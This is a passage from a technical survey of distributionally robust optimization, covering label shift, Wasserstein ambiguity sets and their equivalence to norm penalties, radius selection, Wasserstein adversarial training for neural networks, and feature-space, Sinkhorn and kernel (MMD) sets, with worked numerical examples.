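Subbaswamy and colleagues checked the result against a real shift. They trained a model to diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on emergency visits to a hospital where 11 per cent of patients got a certain test. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but a testing rate of 23 per cent. At $\alpha=0.39$, the worst subsample from the first hospital also had a testing rate of 23 per cent, and the model's estimated accuracy on it was about equal to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison, and they needed the second hospital's testing rate to choose $\alpha$. Accuracy is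 also a poor measure of how well the model detects sepsis, because only 2.1 per cent of patients at the first hospital had it, so a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98 per cent accurate.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that a subpopulation's size is a poor guide to whether a shift is plausible. In their example, doctors test 27 per cent of healthy patients and 73 per cent of sick ones. For any $\alpha$ below 0.27, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They instead describe the shift by a few parameters and limit their size:

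$$\log\frac{P_\delta(\text{test}\mid y)}{1-P_\delta(\text{test}\mid y)}=\log\frac{P(\text{test}\mid y)}{1-P(\text{test}\mid y)}+\delta_0+\delta_1y$$

If $y=1$ denotes sick patients, then with $\delta_0=1$ and $\delta_1=0$ the testing rates become 50 per cent for healthy patients and 88 per cent for sick ones. A separate limit on $\delta_1$ can keep the policy from changing very differently for the two groups.

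Finding the worst parameters exactly is a non-convex problem, and estimates based on reweighting can be very noisy. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near $\delta=0$ by a quadratic function. For a uniform change in testing, the slope of this function at $\delta=0$ is the average covariance between the loss and the test order among patients with the same $y$. A positive slope means that the model tends to do worse on tested patients than on untested patients with the same $y$, so a small increase in testing will raise its average loss.

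Thams and colleagues tried this on artificial photographs of faces, for which they could simulate any shift in attributes such as baldness or glasses. The shifts they found lowered a gender classifier's accuracy from 91.2 to 87.4 per cent on average, compared with the 86.3 per cent the method predicted. A search by reweighting predicted 82.1 per cent, but the shifts it found were milder and the actual accuracy was 88.9 per cent. The test confirms that the approximation works for small shifts in attributes the developer has recorded. It doesn't cover changes in how the images look when those attributes stay the same. They also warn that a low worst-case loss can give false confidence if the developer has left out an important change.

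### When labels given inputs change

A covariate-shift guarantee fails if the relation between inputs and labels changes. Suppose the probability that input A has the label 10 rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The model that predicts 0 for A now has an average loss of 6, twice the supposed worst case. Collecting more unlabelled inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the distribution of inputs hasn't changed.

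The cause may be an unrecorded variable. Duchi and colleagues mention that income or location may affect reoffending and differ between racial groups, which makes their assumption doubtful for the COMPAS data. Their extension assumes that knowing the hidden variable would change the conditional risk by at most $\delta$. The worst-case loss then exceeds the covariate-shift bound by at most $\delta$, so $\delta=4$ would give a valid bound of $3+4=7$ in the example. As $\delta$ grows, their training method approaches DRO over cases. $\delta$ can't be estimated from the data, because they don't contain the hidden variable.

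A model trained with DRO may still do better than one trained with ERM when the guarantee fails. Duchi and colleagues trained models on 1,500 red wines to predict quality from chemical measurements, then tested them on white wines, which probably differ in more than their mix of inputs. DRO over inputs had a lower loss than both ERM and DRO over cases, on average and on the worst subgroups of every size they tried. Topic CVaR likewise reduced perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, a kind of text missing from its training data. Both test sets were fairly similar to the training data, so these results are weak evidence about larger changes.

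Recent work puts an explicit limit on label changes. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses one radius for changes in inputs and another for changes in labels given inputs (concept shift). *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (2026) includes the reverse of a covariate-shift set. The modeller prescribes the input distribution, and the adversary changes the labels within a divergence limit. This would suit a developer who has inputs from the new setting but no labels yet. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) provides statistical theory for a conditional form of group DRO.

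These sets still need a limit on how much the labels may change. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes measuring this change by using optimal transport to match inputs from the old and new settings, then averaging the Wasserstein distance between the label distributions of the matched inputs. The definition also works when labels are noisy. But estimating it requires labels from both settings, so a developer can base the limit only on shifts that have already happened.

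## Wasserstein balls and their link to norm regularization

The divergence balls considered so far only reweight the sampled points, so they can't contain a continuous true distribution $P$. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) give this as a reason to use Wasserstein balls. These also let probability move to new points, so they contain $P$ if they are large enough.

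This changes which models count as robust. Suppose classifiers A and B are both right on every training point, and every point lies 0.1 from A's decision boundary and 1 from B's. Reweighting can't raise the error of either. But if the transport cost is distance and the radius is 0.05, a Wasserstein adversary can push half the points just across A's boundary, since $0.5\times0.1=0.05$, and only 5 per cent of them across B's, so the worst-case error is 50 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B. Unlike with divergence balls, worst-case error doesn't depend on ordinary error alone, and the adversary can raise the error of a model that fits every training point.

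Wasserstein balls handle changes in group shares badly, though. If two groups lie 5 units apart, raising one from 10 to 20 per cent of the data requires a radius of $0.1\times5=0.5$, which also lets the adversary move every training point by half a unit. A chi-square ball of radius 0.056 allows the same change in shares without letting the adversary move any points.

### The worst nearby point, net of a price

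For a Wasserstein ball, the dual form needs only one number. The average cost of the adversary's transport plan may not exceed the radius $r$, and as with divergence balls, a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of cost replaces this limit. The adversary can then treat each training point separately, and does best by sending all of its mass to the location with the highest loss net of the price:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_i\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)\big]\right\}$$

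As before, every value of the Lagrange multiplier gives an upper bound on the worst average loss. The lowest bound is exact because the average loss and the average transport cost are both linear in the transport plan, so the adversary's problem is an infinite-dimensional linear program. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, Blanchet and Murthy, and Gao and Kleywegt proved versions of this result in 2015 and 2016. Blanchet and Murthy's version allows infinite transport costs, which can be used to forbid some moves.

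The supremum over $z$ can still be hard to compute. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data point, the problem becomes a finite convex program. For piecewise linear losses, it is a linear program if distance is measured by the sum of the absolute coordinate changes or by the largest of them. Earlier methods relied on global search with no guarantee of finding the optimum.

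The cost also has to grow at least as fast as the loss. Suppose all the data sit at 0, the loss is $z^2$ and the cost is distance. With a radius of 0.01, the adversary can move a fraction $0.01/t$ of the mass to distance $t$. The total transport cost is 0.01 for every $t$, but the average loss rises by $0.01t$, which has no upper limit. The worst-case loss is therefore infinite, and the same holds for every positive radius. Using squared distance as the cost avoids this.

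### Logistic regression with fixed labels

Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$ and the loss be $\log(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x})$. Moving an input costs the distance it travels, and changing a label costs infinitely much. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, show that the robust loss is then

$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\theta\cdot x_i}\right)+r\,\|\theta\|_*$$

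The dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the largest change in $\theta\cdot x$ that a move of length 1 can cause. The logistic loss rises by less than 1 per unit of lost margin, but this rate approaches 1 as the margin becomes very negative. If $\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*$, no move raises the loss by more than $\lambda$ times its length, so every point keeps its own loss. If $\lambda<\|\theta\|_*$, long moves can raise the loss by more than $\lambda$ times their length, and the excess grows without limit, so the dual value is infinite. The dual is therefore minimized at $\lambda=\|\theta\|_*$, where the term $\lambda r$ becomes the penalty $r\|\theta\|_*$.

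For weights $(3,4)$ and a radius of 0.1, the penalty depends on how one measures distance:

| Length of a move | Most damaging move of length 1 (up to sign) | Change in margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Largest coordinate change | (1, 1) | 7 | 0.7 |
| Sum of coordinate changes | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.4 |

The second cost lets the adversary change every input at once, and it produces the sum-of-absolute-weights penalty that the LASSO uses to set many weights to zero. The third limits the total change across all inputs, so the adversary changes only the input with the largest absolute weight. The same formula holds for the hinge loss of support vector machines.

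Even with the labels fixed, the ball is not a covariate-shift set, because the adversary moves each label along with its input. A positive example can therefore end up among inputs that are almost always negative. Only the overall share of each label is sure to stay the same.

The penalty corresponds to a worst distribution in which a handful of points become extreme outliers on the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose that every training point has a margin of 2 and so a loss of 0.127. Moving all of them by 0.1 in the worst Euclidean direction lowers the margins to 1.5 and raises the average loss by only 0.07. Moving 1 per cent of them by 10 units raises it by 0.48, and moving 0.1 per cent by 100 units raises it by almost 0.5, the full penalty. If the inputs have a limited range, such outliers can't occur and the penalty overstates the worst case. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein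 Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) gives the general rule that, when the transport cost is distance, the worst average loss exceeds the ordinary one by at most the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. The excess equals this bound if the space is unbounded and the loss approaches that slope far from the data.

A 2-Wasserstein ball, whose cost is squared distance, makes long moves expensive. At the same radius of 0.1, the adversary can do no better in this example than move every point by 0.1, for the increase of 0.07. For small radii, the penalty is approximately

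$$r\left(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_x\ell_i\|_*^2\right)^{1/2}$$

which gives 0.06 here. This is the counterpart of the variance penalty from a chi-square ball. The chi-square penalty depends on how much the loss differs between training points, and would be zero in this example because all the losses are equal. The Wasserstein penalty depends on how fast the loss changes around each point.

For linear regression with squared loss and fixed responses, the same cost has an exact formula. Moving an input by a distance $t$ changes its residual by at most $t\|\theta\|_*$. If the average squared distance is at most $r^2$, the root mean square of the residuals can therefore rise by at most $r\|\theta\|_*$, and the adversary achieves this by moving each point in proportion to its residual. The worst-case loss is

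$$\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+r\|\theta\|_*\right)^2$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data. With an MSE of 4, a radius of 0.1 and a dual norm of 5, it is 6.25. If distance is the largest coordinate change, minimizing this expression is the square-root LASSO, a method that statisticians had already developed for other reasons. If the adversary may also move the responses at the same price, the norm of $\theta$ becomes the norm of the longer vector $(-\theta,1)$.

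### The radius needed to contain the true distribution

If the ball contains $P$, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss of every model at once, however rich the model class. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the necessary radius from a theorem of Fournier and Guillin. For data with light tails in $d>2$ dimensions, the probability that $P$ lies farther than $r\le1$ from the sample is at most $c_1e^{-c_2nr^d}$. Setting this equal to the accepted risk $\beta$ gives

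$$r=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/d}$$

Raising the confidence level takes little extra data, because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm, but halving the radius in $d$ dimensions takes $2^d$ times as much data, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, or 1,024 times as much for $d=10$. This is because $n$ points spread through a unit cube leave gaps about $n^{-1/d}$ wide, and the mass of a continuous distribution has to cross these gaps to reach the sample. For a million points, the gaps are about 0.001 wide in two dimensions, 0.25 in ten and 0.87 in a hundred.

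Leaving out constants, a radius of 0.25 would add a penalty of about 1.26 to the logistic model with weights $(3,4)$ and eight further weights of zero. A model whose weights are all zero has a loss of 0.69 on every example and no penalty, so its robust objective would be lower even if the first model fitted the training data perfectly.

No analysis can improve the rate $n^{-1/d}$ if the ball must contain a general $P$. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that containing $P$ is sufficient for the guarantee, not necessary. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages over all functions with slope at most 1. Most of those functions are unlike the loss of any model the developer would consider. A linear classifier's loss depends on the input only through the number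 $\theta\cdot x$, and Kuhn and colleagues cite work that uses this to reduce the problem to one dimension, where the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call their radius over-conservative and recommend cross-validation or resampling in practice.

### Radii of order $n^{-1/2}$

Blanchet and colleagues ask for less than coverage of $P$. Let $\theta_*$ be the best parameters under $P$. Their method, robust Wasserstein profile inference, looks for the smallest radius at which the ball contains, with a chosen confidence, *some* distribution for which $\theta_*$ is optimal. The profile function measures how far away the nearest such distribution is:

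$$R_n(\theta)=\min_Q\left\{W_c(Q,\hat P_n):\ \mathbb E_Q[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;Z)]=0\right\}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, the radius is the 95 per cent quantile of $R_n(\theta_*)$.

Estimating a mean shows how much smaller this lets the radius be. Shifting every sample point by $\mu-\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the sample average, gives the sample the true mean $\mu$. This moves the sample a Wasserstein distance of $|\bar x-\mu|$, the smallest distance that can correct the mean. For large samples, a radius of $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ is therefore enough for about 95% confidence, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data. The shifted sample is still discrete even if $P$ is continuous, but the estimate depends only on the mean. Blanchet and colleagues explain that, in general, the ball has to account for error in $d$ parameters instead of a whole distribution.

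For logistic regression, the exact quantile depends on the unknown $\theta_*$, but they derive a simpler upper bound that doesn't. To compute it, one draws normal random vectors with mean zero and covariance $\mathbb E[XX^\top]$, estimated from the data, and measures their lengths in the norm used for the transport cost. The radius is the 95 per cent quantile of these lengths, divided by $\sqrt n$. For two uncorrelated inputs with variance 1 and Euclidean cost, the quantile is 2.45. This gives the radius of 0.1 from the earlier example at about 600 observations, and a radius of 0.00245 at a million.

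When the number of inputs $d$ is large, the square-root LASSO's radius grows only like $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Going from ten inputs to a million roughly doubles the radius, as long as the sample is large enough for the approximation to hold.

Blanchet and colleagues tested the rule on simulated linear regressions with 300 inputs, only three of which affected the response. The noise has variance 100, so no method can expect a test error below that. The average test errors over 100 runs were:

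| Training points | Least squares | Square-root LASSO, cross-validated | Square-root LASSO, profile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 702.7 | 117.3 | 122.6 |
| 700 | 178.4 | 115.5 | 118.0 |
| 3,500 | 114.8 | 113.8 | 108.4 |
| 10,000 | 107.7 | 112.8 | 106.0 |

The rule needs only one fit, while cross-validation repeats the fit for many penalty strengths. The rule does slightly worse than cross-validation on small samples and better on large ones. The large-sample result may overstate the rule's advantage, because cross-validation probably searched too narrow a range of penalties. With 10,000 points, it did worse than least squares, which it could in principle have nearly matched by choosing a penalty near zero. On real diabetes data with 142 training points, the rule's error was 0.60, compared with 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 for least squares.

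Apart from the separate result for the square-root LASSO, the theory behind the rule holds only in the limit of large samples with a fixed number of inputs. Gao proves a guarantee for finite samples and general losses. The argument starts from the fact that the sampling error of an average loss depends on how much the loss varies with the data, which a Wasserstein ball also penalizes. If $P$ is a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, a loss with slope at most $L$ has a standard deviation of at most $L$, so in large samples its average falls more than $1.64L/\sqrt n$ below the expected loss at most 5 per cent of the time. If the loss attains its steepest slope far from the data, a radius of $1.64/\sqrt n$ adds $1.64L/\sqrt n$ to the training average, which is enough to cover this error regardless of the dimension.

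This argument is for one model fixed in advance. To cover all models at once, Gao has to bring in the richness of the model class, which the coverage argument never needed. Under conditions on $P$ and the losses, a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms, guarantees with high probability that

$$\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\max_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]+\epsilon_n\qquad\text{for every }\theta$$

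where $p$ is between 1 and 2 and $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$, again up to logarithms. The ball still doesn't contain $P$. It only has to raise the training loss by enough, as a small chi-square ball does through the variance.

### Fixed radii and general transport costs

When the radius is fixed to allow for a real shift in distribution, the statistical question is whether the worst case around the sample is close to the worst case around $P$. Birrell and Shen (2026) bound the difference for a wide range of transport costs in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*. For losses between 0 and 1, the lowest robust loss on the sample exceeds its population value by $2D_n+\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, and the same bound holds for the probability that it falls below by that much.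 The term $D_n$ measures the richness of the model class and, under suitable assumptions, shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 points and $\epsilon=0.02$, the bound on each probability is about 0.03 per cent. This result supports using the sample to solve the robust problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the future distribution will lie in the ball.

Their costs include one that makes moves up to a distance $\delta$ free and longer ones impossible, and softer versions that charge for the distance beyond $\delta$. They also cover sets in which the adversary first reweights the training points and then moves them:

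$$D_f^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\min_{\eta}\left\{D_f(\eta\,\|\,P)+W_c(\eta,Q)\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is the reweighted distribution before any point moves. With the KL divergence, the dual is the log of an average of exponentials, where each loss is replaced by its worst nearby value after subtracting a penalty for moving the point. Such a set can cover both a change in group shares and small movements of the inputs, without the huge radius that a pure Wasserstein ball would need when the groups are far apart. Birrell and Shen prove this part only for classification.

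Other costs account for units. If one input is age in years and another is income in dollars, Euclidean distance treats one year and one dollar as equal changes. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) allows the cost $(z-z')^\top M(z-z')$, where the matrix $M$ can reflect the scale and correlation of the data. If $M$ is the inverse covariance matrix of the inputs and the responses stay fixed, the dual norm in the regression formula becomes the standard deviation of $\theta\cdot x$, which doesn't depend on the units. The penalty then increases with the spread of the model's predictions, whatever the size of the individual weights.

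### What the robust view adds to a known penalty

For linear models, critics can fairly object that Wasserstein DRO rederives regularizers that people already used. Anyone who trains a logistic regression with a norm penalty is already solving a Wasserstein DRO problem. Varying the strength of the more common squared Euclidean penalty produces the same family of models as varying the strength of the unsquared one. ERM also has some protection against distribution shift. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) bounds its loss after a shift, using the fact that a loss with a limited slope can't change much on average if the distribution doesn't move far.

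The usual reply is that the robust view explains the penalties and helps to set their strength. It connects the choice of norm to a claim about the data. A sum-of-absolute-weights penalty suits small errors in all inputs at once, while a largest-weight penalty suits errors whose total is limited. The profile rule turns a confidence level into a penalty strength. For the square-root LASSO, this strength closely matches one that statisticians had already derived another way, which Blanchet and colleagues take as support for their approach. The match is good evidence that the rule is sensible, but it also means the rule is unlikely to produce much better models than before.

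The robust view matters more in practice when a developer expects a shift. The profile rule and cross-validation on the training distribution both tend to choose weaker penalties as data accumulate. A developer who expects inputs to move by 0.1 on average should keep the radius at 0.1 even with a million observations. In the two-input example, that is about 40 times the radius the profile rule gives for that many observations.

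The objection is also much weaker for nonlinear models. The direction that most increases a neural network's loss varies from input to input, so no norm of the weights gives the exact robust loss, and training has to search for the worst nearby points.

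## The choice of transport cost for neural networks

For a neural network, the search for the worst nearby input can involve thousands of pixels and get stuck in local maxima. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) showed that the search becomes easy if the penalty for moving the input is large enough. The result leaves open the choice of transport cost, which determines which inputs count as nearby. The obvious cost for images, the distance between pixel values, is a poor measure of how much an image has changed in meaning.

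### A price that makes the search easy

Sinha and colleagues give up the fixed radius and instead fix the price $\lambda$ from the Wasserstein dual. Training then minimizes the average of a penalized loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_\lambda(\theta;z_i),\qquad \varphi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)=\max_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\,c(z,z_i)\big\}$$

Suppose $c$ is half the squared distance and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then the loss curves upward by at most $L$ in any direction, while the penalty $\lambda c$ curves upward by exactly $\lambda$. If $\lambda>L$, the loss minus the penalty is concave, so it has a single maximum and gradient ascent finds it quickly.

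For the logistic model with weights $(3,4)$, $L$ is $25/4=6.25$. With a penalty coefficient of 2, the penalized loss for a training point with a margin of 5 has two local maxima. Gradient ascent from the original input stops after moving 0.018, where the penalized loss is 0.007, although a move of 2.5 would raise it to 1.25. With a coefficient of 10, the search is reliable because the penalty keeps the moves short, leaving only one maximum, very close to the original point.

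Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and move the input by gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)$. The experiments use 15 ascent steps.
3. Take an ordinary gradient descent step on $\theta$, with the loss at the moved input.

The third step doesn't have to account for how the best move depends on $\theta$, because at the maximum, a small change in the move has no first-order effect on the penalized loss. For $\lambda>L$ and a smooth loss, the procedure approaches a stationary point at the same rate as SGD in ordinary non-convex training. An inexact search in the second step adds an error that doesn't grow with the number of iterations. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

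The theory excludes the most common activation function, the ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,t)$. Its slope jumps at zero, so no finite $L$ exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). A smooth network can still have a very large $L$, and a penalty above $L$ then gives almost no robustness.

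### The certificate

The same calculation yields an upper bound on the worst-case loss around the true distribution $P$. With high probability, for every model, price and radius $r$ at once,

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n$$

The first two terms come from the dual, where any penalty parameter gives a valid bound, and $\epsilon_n$ allows for sampling error. Leaving $\epsilon_n$ aside, the bound is exact for the sample when $r$ equals the average transport cost of the adversary's changes to the training set. Suppose every training point of the logistic model has a margin of 2 and the penalty parameter is 10. The adversary then moves each point by 0.086 at a transport cost of 0.0037, and the penalized loss is 0.152.

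| Radius | Bound without $\epsilon_n$ | Worst-case loss on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 0.127 |
| 0.0037 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| 0.01 | 0.252 | 0.243 |

The sampling term is the weak part. It is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a model with $d$ parameters. With a million parameters and 60,000 images, this is about 4 before constants, while a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3. Sinha and colleagues leave the term out of their plots and concede that it may be too large for security-critical use. They also give a version for a fixed test set, which needs no sampling term but covers only perturbations of those examples.

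### A limit on each point or on the average

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. It minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|u\|\le\delta}\ell\big(\theta;(x_i+u,\,y_i)\big)$$

so every input may move by up to $\delta$. A Wasserstein ball limits only the average cost. Suppose that all training points lie 0.2 from the decision boundary. With $\delta=0.1$, no point can cross it. With squared distance as the cost and a radius of $0.1^2=0.01$, the adversary can spend 0.04 on each of a quarter of the points and push them all to the boundary, for a worst-case error of 25 per cent.

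Every set of moves that adversarial training allows also fits the average budget, so the Wasserstein worst case is at least as bad. Birrell and Shen consider a cost that is zero up to $\delta$ and infinite beyond it, which recovers adversarial training exactly. Staib and Jegelka (2017) present DRO in this way in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. They point out that the adversary in adversarial training acts on the training set, which makes it harder to reason about perturbed test data. A certificate for the whole distribution addresses this problem, at least when the sampling term is small.

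Sinha and colleagues compared their method with several forms of adversarial training on MNIST, using a small convolutional network with ELUs. They set $\delta$ for each competing method so that $\delta^2$ matched the average squared distance that their own adversary moved the training images. All methods, including ERM, kept at least 99 per cent accuracy on unmodified test images. Under attacks of 15 gradient steps, every adversarial method had lower error than ERM. Their method had the lowest error, even when the attack limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the Euclidean distance.

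With the transport penalty used in the paper's experiments, about 0.37, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98 per cent of the training images. When the penalty was halved, concavity failed for more than 10 per cent of the images, and the methods became harder to tell apart. Against large attacks, the paper's method did worse than adversarial training designed for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and the paper describes its method as one more heuristic in that range. The attacks are approximate searches, so withstanding them doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists.

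Their last experiment is closer to a natural shift. An agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, in episodes of at most 400 steps. During the robust agent's training, an adversary alters the next state to lower the reward and pays for the distance. The researchers then changed the physics, which training had never varied:

| Environment | Ordinary agent: average steps | Robust agent: average steps |
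|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These gains are large, but the state consists of the pole's angle and its rate of change, which the agent stores in a table of 30 by 15 cells. A small distance between two such states means that the situations are similar, which is much less true of images.

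### When the nearest image has another label

For example, a 784-pixel image might show a white handwritten 8 on a black background, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the digit covering 150 pixels. Turning the background grey changes 634 pixels by 0.5. Erasing 25 white pixels on the left side can turn the 8 into a 3.

| Change | Euclidean distance | Largest pixel change | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
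| Grey background | 12.6 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Part of the digit erased | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Every pixel grey | 14 | 0.5 | None |

A Euclidean limit large enough to allow the grey background also allows the erasure. Limiting the largest pixel change to 0.5 rules out erasing white pixels completely, but it allows a uniformly grey image with no digit. Both limits work as defences against tiny perturbations, since a small enough radius rules out all of these changes, but neither gives a useful set if the developer expects new backgrounds.

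Sinha and colleagues set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so the adversary in the erasure example would present a 3 labeled as an 8. Something similar happened in their experiment, where they lowered the penalty on transport until each network misread a test image of an 8. Their own network then predicted 3, and they note that its mistakes look reasonable to a human. They take this as a sign that the network has learned sensible features, which seems right. It also means that training with such a low penalty would teach the network the wrong label for some images.

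A finite cost $\kappa$ for changing labels has a different effect. For binary logistic loss, flipping the label of a correctly classified point with margin $m$ raises its loss by exactly $m$, because

$$\log(1+e^{m})-\log(1+e^{-m})=m$$

If inputs are fixed, the adversary flips every label for which $m>\lambda\kappa$, so training discourages margins above $\lambda\kappa$. This is sensible if later labels may be unreliable. However, it doesn't lead the adversary to relabel the erased 8 as a 3, because the cost of the flip doesn't depend on what the image shows. Other costs restrict where an image may change. For example, an infinite cost outside a small region limits the adversary to changes like a sticker on a road sign.

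### Distance in a learned feature space

The usual answer to the pixel problem is to measure distance between the features that a network computes. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use the output $g(x)$ of the last hidden layer:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2\ \text{ if } y=y',\qquad\infty\ \text{ otherwise}$$

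The adversary still changes pixels, but the transport cost depends only on how much the features change as a result. The method trains the network briefly, creates altered copies of the training images by gradient ascent, adds them to the dataset and repeats these steps. Each round can alter copies from earlier rounds, so the images can move further from the originals. A final, longer round of training then uses all the images.

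Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections of digits that they hadn't used in training. At the same penalty weight, the feature cost gave higher accuracy than the pixel cost. On three collections, including house numbers from street photographs, their method beat ERM at every penalty weight they tried, which is useful because a developer can't tune the weight on a domain that hasn't appeared yet. Accuracy fell on the fourth collection, USPS, whose digits look much like MNIST digits. They suspect a trade-off between performance on domains close to the training data and on domains far from it.

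They also trained networks to label each pixel of simulated street scenes, using scenes from one season or kind of weather, and tested them in other cities and conditions. Their method did better than ERM in most cases, and always by a clear margin when the training scenes were at night, which had biased the ERM network toward darkness. These are much better tests of natural shift than attacks on pixels, though the street scenes are simulated and the digit task is easy by current standards.

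For a classifier with weight vector $v_j$ for class $j$ and predicted probabilities $p_j$, the penalized loss at a high price is approximately

$$\ell+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\|v_y-\sum_jp_jv_j\Big\|^2$$

(Volpi and colleagues write $1/\lambda$, which doesn't match the one half in their cost.) The penalty is close to zero when the network gives the right label a probability close to 1, so this adversary gains little from small moves against a network that fits its training data. Most of their experiments set $\lambda$ to 1 or less, where the approximation probably fails. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) finds the feature-space constraint too restrictive for creating new domains, and adds a term that relaxes it and pushes the altered images further away.

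A deeper problem is that the transport cost is computed from the features of the network being trained. If the network relies on the background, an 8 on grey has very different features from an 8 on black, so changing the background has a high transport cost. If the network ignores the background, the change has no transport cost, but it also does no harm. The transport cost therefore discourages the change most when training on it would help most. Using features from a separate network avoids this circularity, but the developer then depends on whatever that network learned from its own training data.

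### Making stable features expensive

With a linear model and named features, a developer can state directly which ones should stay fixed. Suppose that one feature describes an object's shape and another its background, with weights $\theta_s$ and $\theta_b$. If squared changes in them cost $a_s$ and $a_b$ per unit, the norm in the Wasserstein penalty becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta_s^2}{a_s}+\frac{\theta_b^2}{a_b}}$$

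If shape and background both have a transport cost of 1, a model with weights $(3,4)$ on shape and background and one with weights $(5,0)$ both have norm 5. If shape costs 100 and background 1, the norms are 4.01 and 0.5, so training strongly favours the second model, which ignores the background.

A developer with data from several places or periods can set the transport costs by finding features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them, and assigning a high cost to moving those features. This works if the next change resembles the past ones. If a supposedly stable feature changes, the high cost does harm because it has led the model to rely on that feature.

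### Sinkhorn, kernel and data-geometry sets

Several variants keep the idea of nearby distributions but change how the adversary can reach them. Sinkhorn DRO adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which makes the adversary spread the mass of each training point over many locations. With half the squared distance as the cost and smoothing strength $\epsilon$, the penalized loss becomes, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the model,

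$$\lambda\epsilon\,\log\mathbb E_{\xi}\!\left[e^{\,\ell(\theta;\,z_i+\sqrt\epsilon\,\xi)/(\lambda\epsilon)}\right]$$

where $\xi$ is standard normal noise. This is the KL formula applied to noisy copies of a single point, so the result lies between their average loss and their maximum. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, credit Sinkhorn sets with allowing continuous distributions while staying tractable.

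The search needs no gradient ascent, but a few copies with random noise will rarely come close to the worst perturbation, because in an image of 784 pixels only about 1/28 of the noise's length typically points along any given direction. The underlying transport cost also stays the same, so a grey background is as far away as before.

A kernel ball uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of points within each distribution with their average similarity across the two:

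$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q,P)=\mathbb E\,k(Z,\tilde Z)+\mathbb E\,k(Y,\tilde Y)-2\,\mathbb E\,k(Z,Y)$$

Here $Z,\tilde Z$ are independent draws from $Q$, and $Y,\tilde Y$ from $P$. Let the similarity be $k(z,y)=e^{-\|z-y\|^2/2}$. Moving all the data from 0 to 0.1 gives an MMD of 0.1, as with a Wasserstein distance. Moving them to 10 gives 1.41, and so does moving them to 1,000. Once an outlier is far away, moving it farther therefore hardly changes the MMD.

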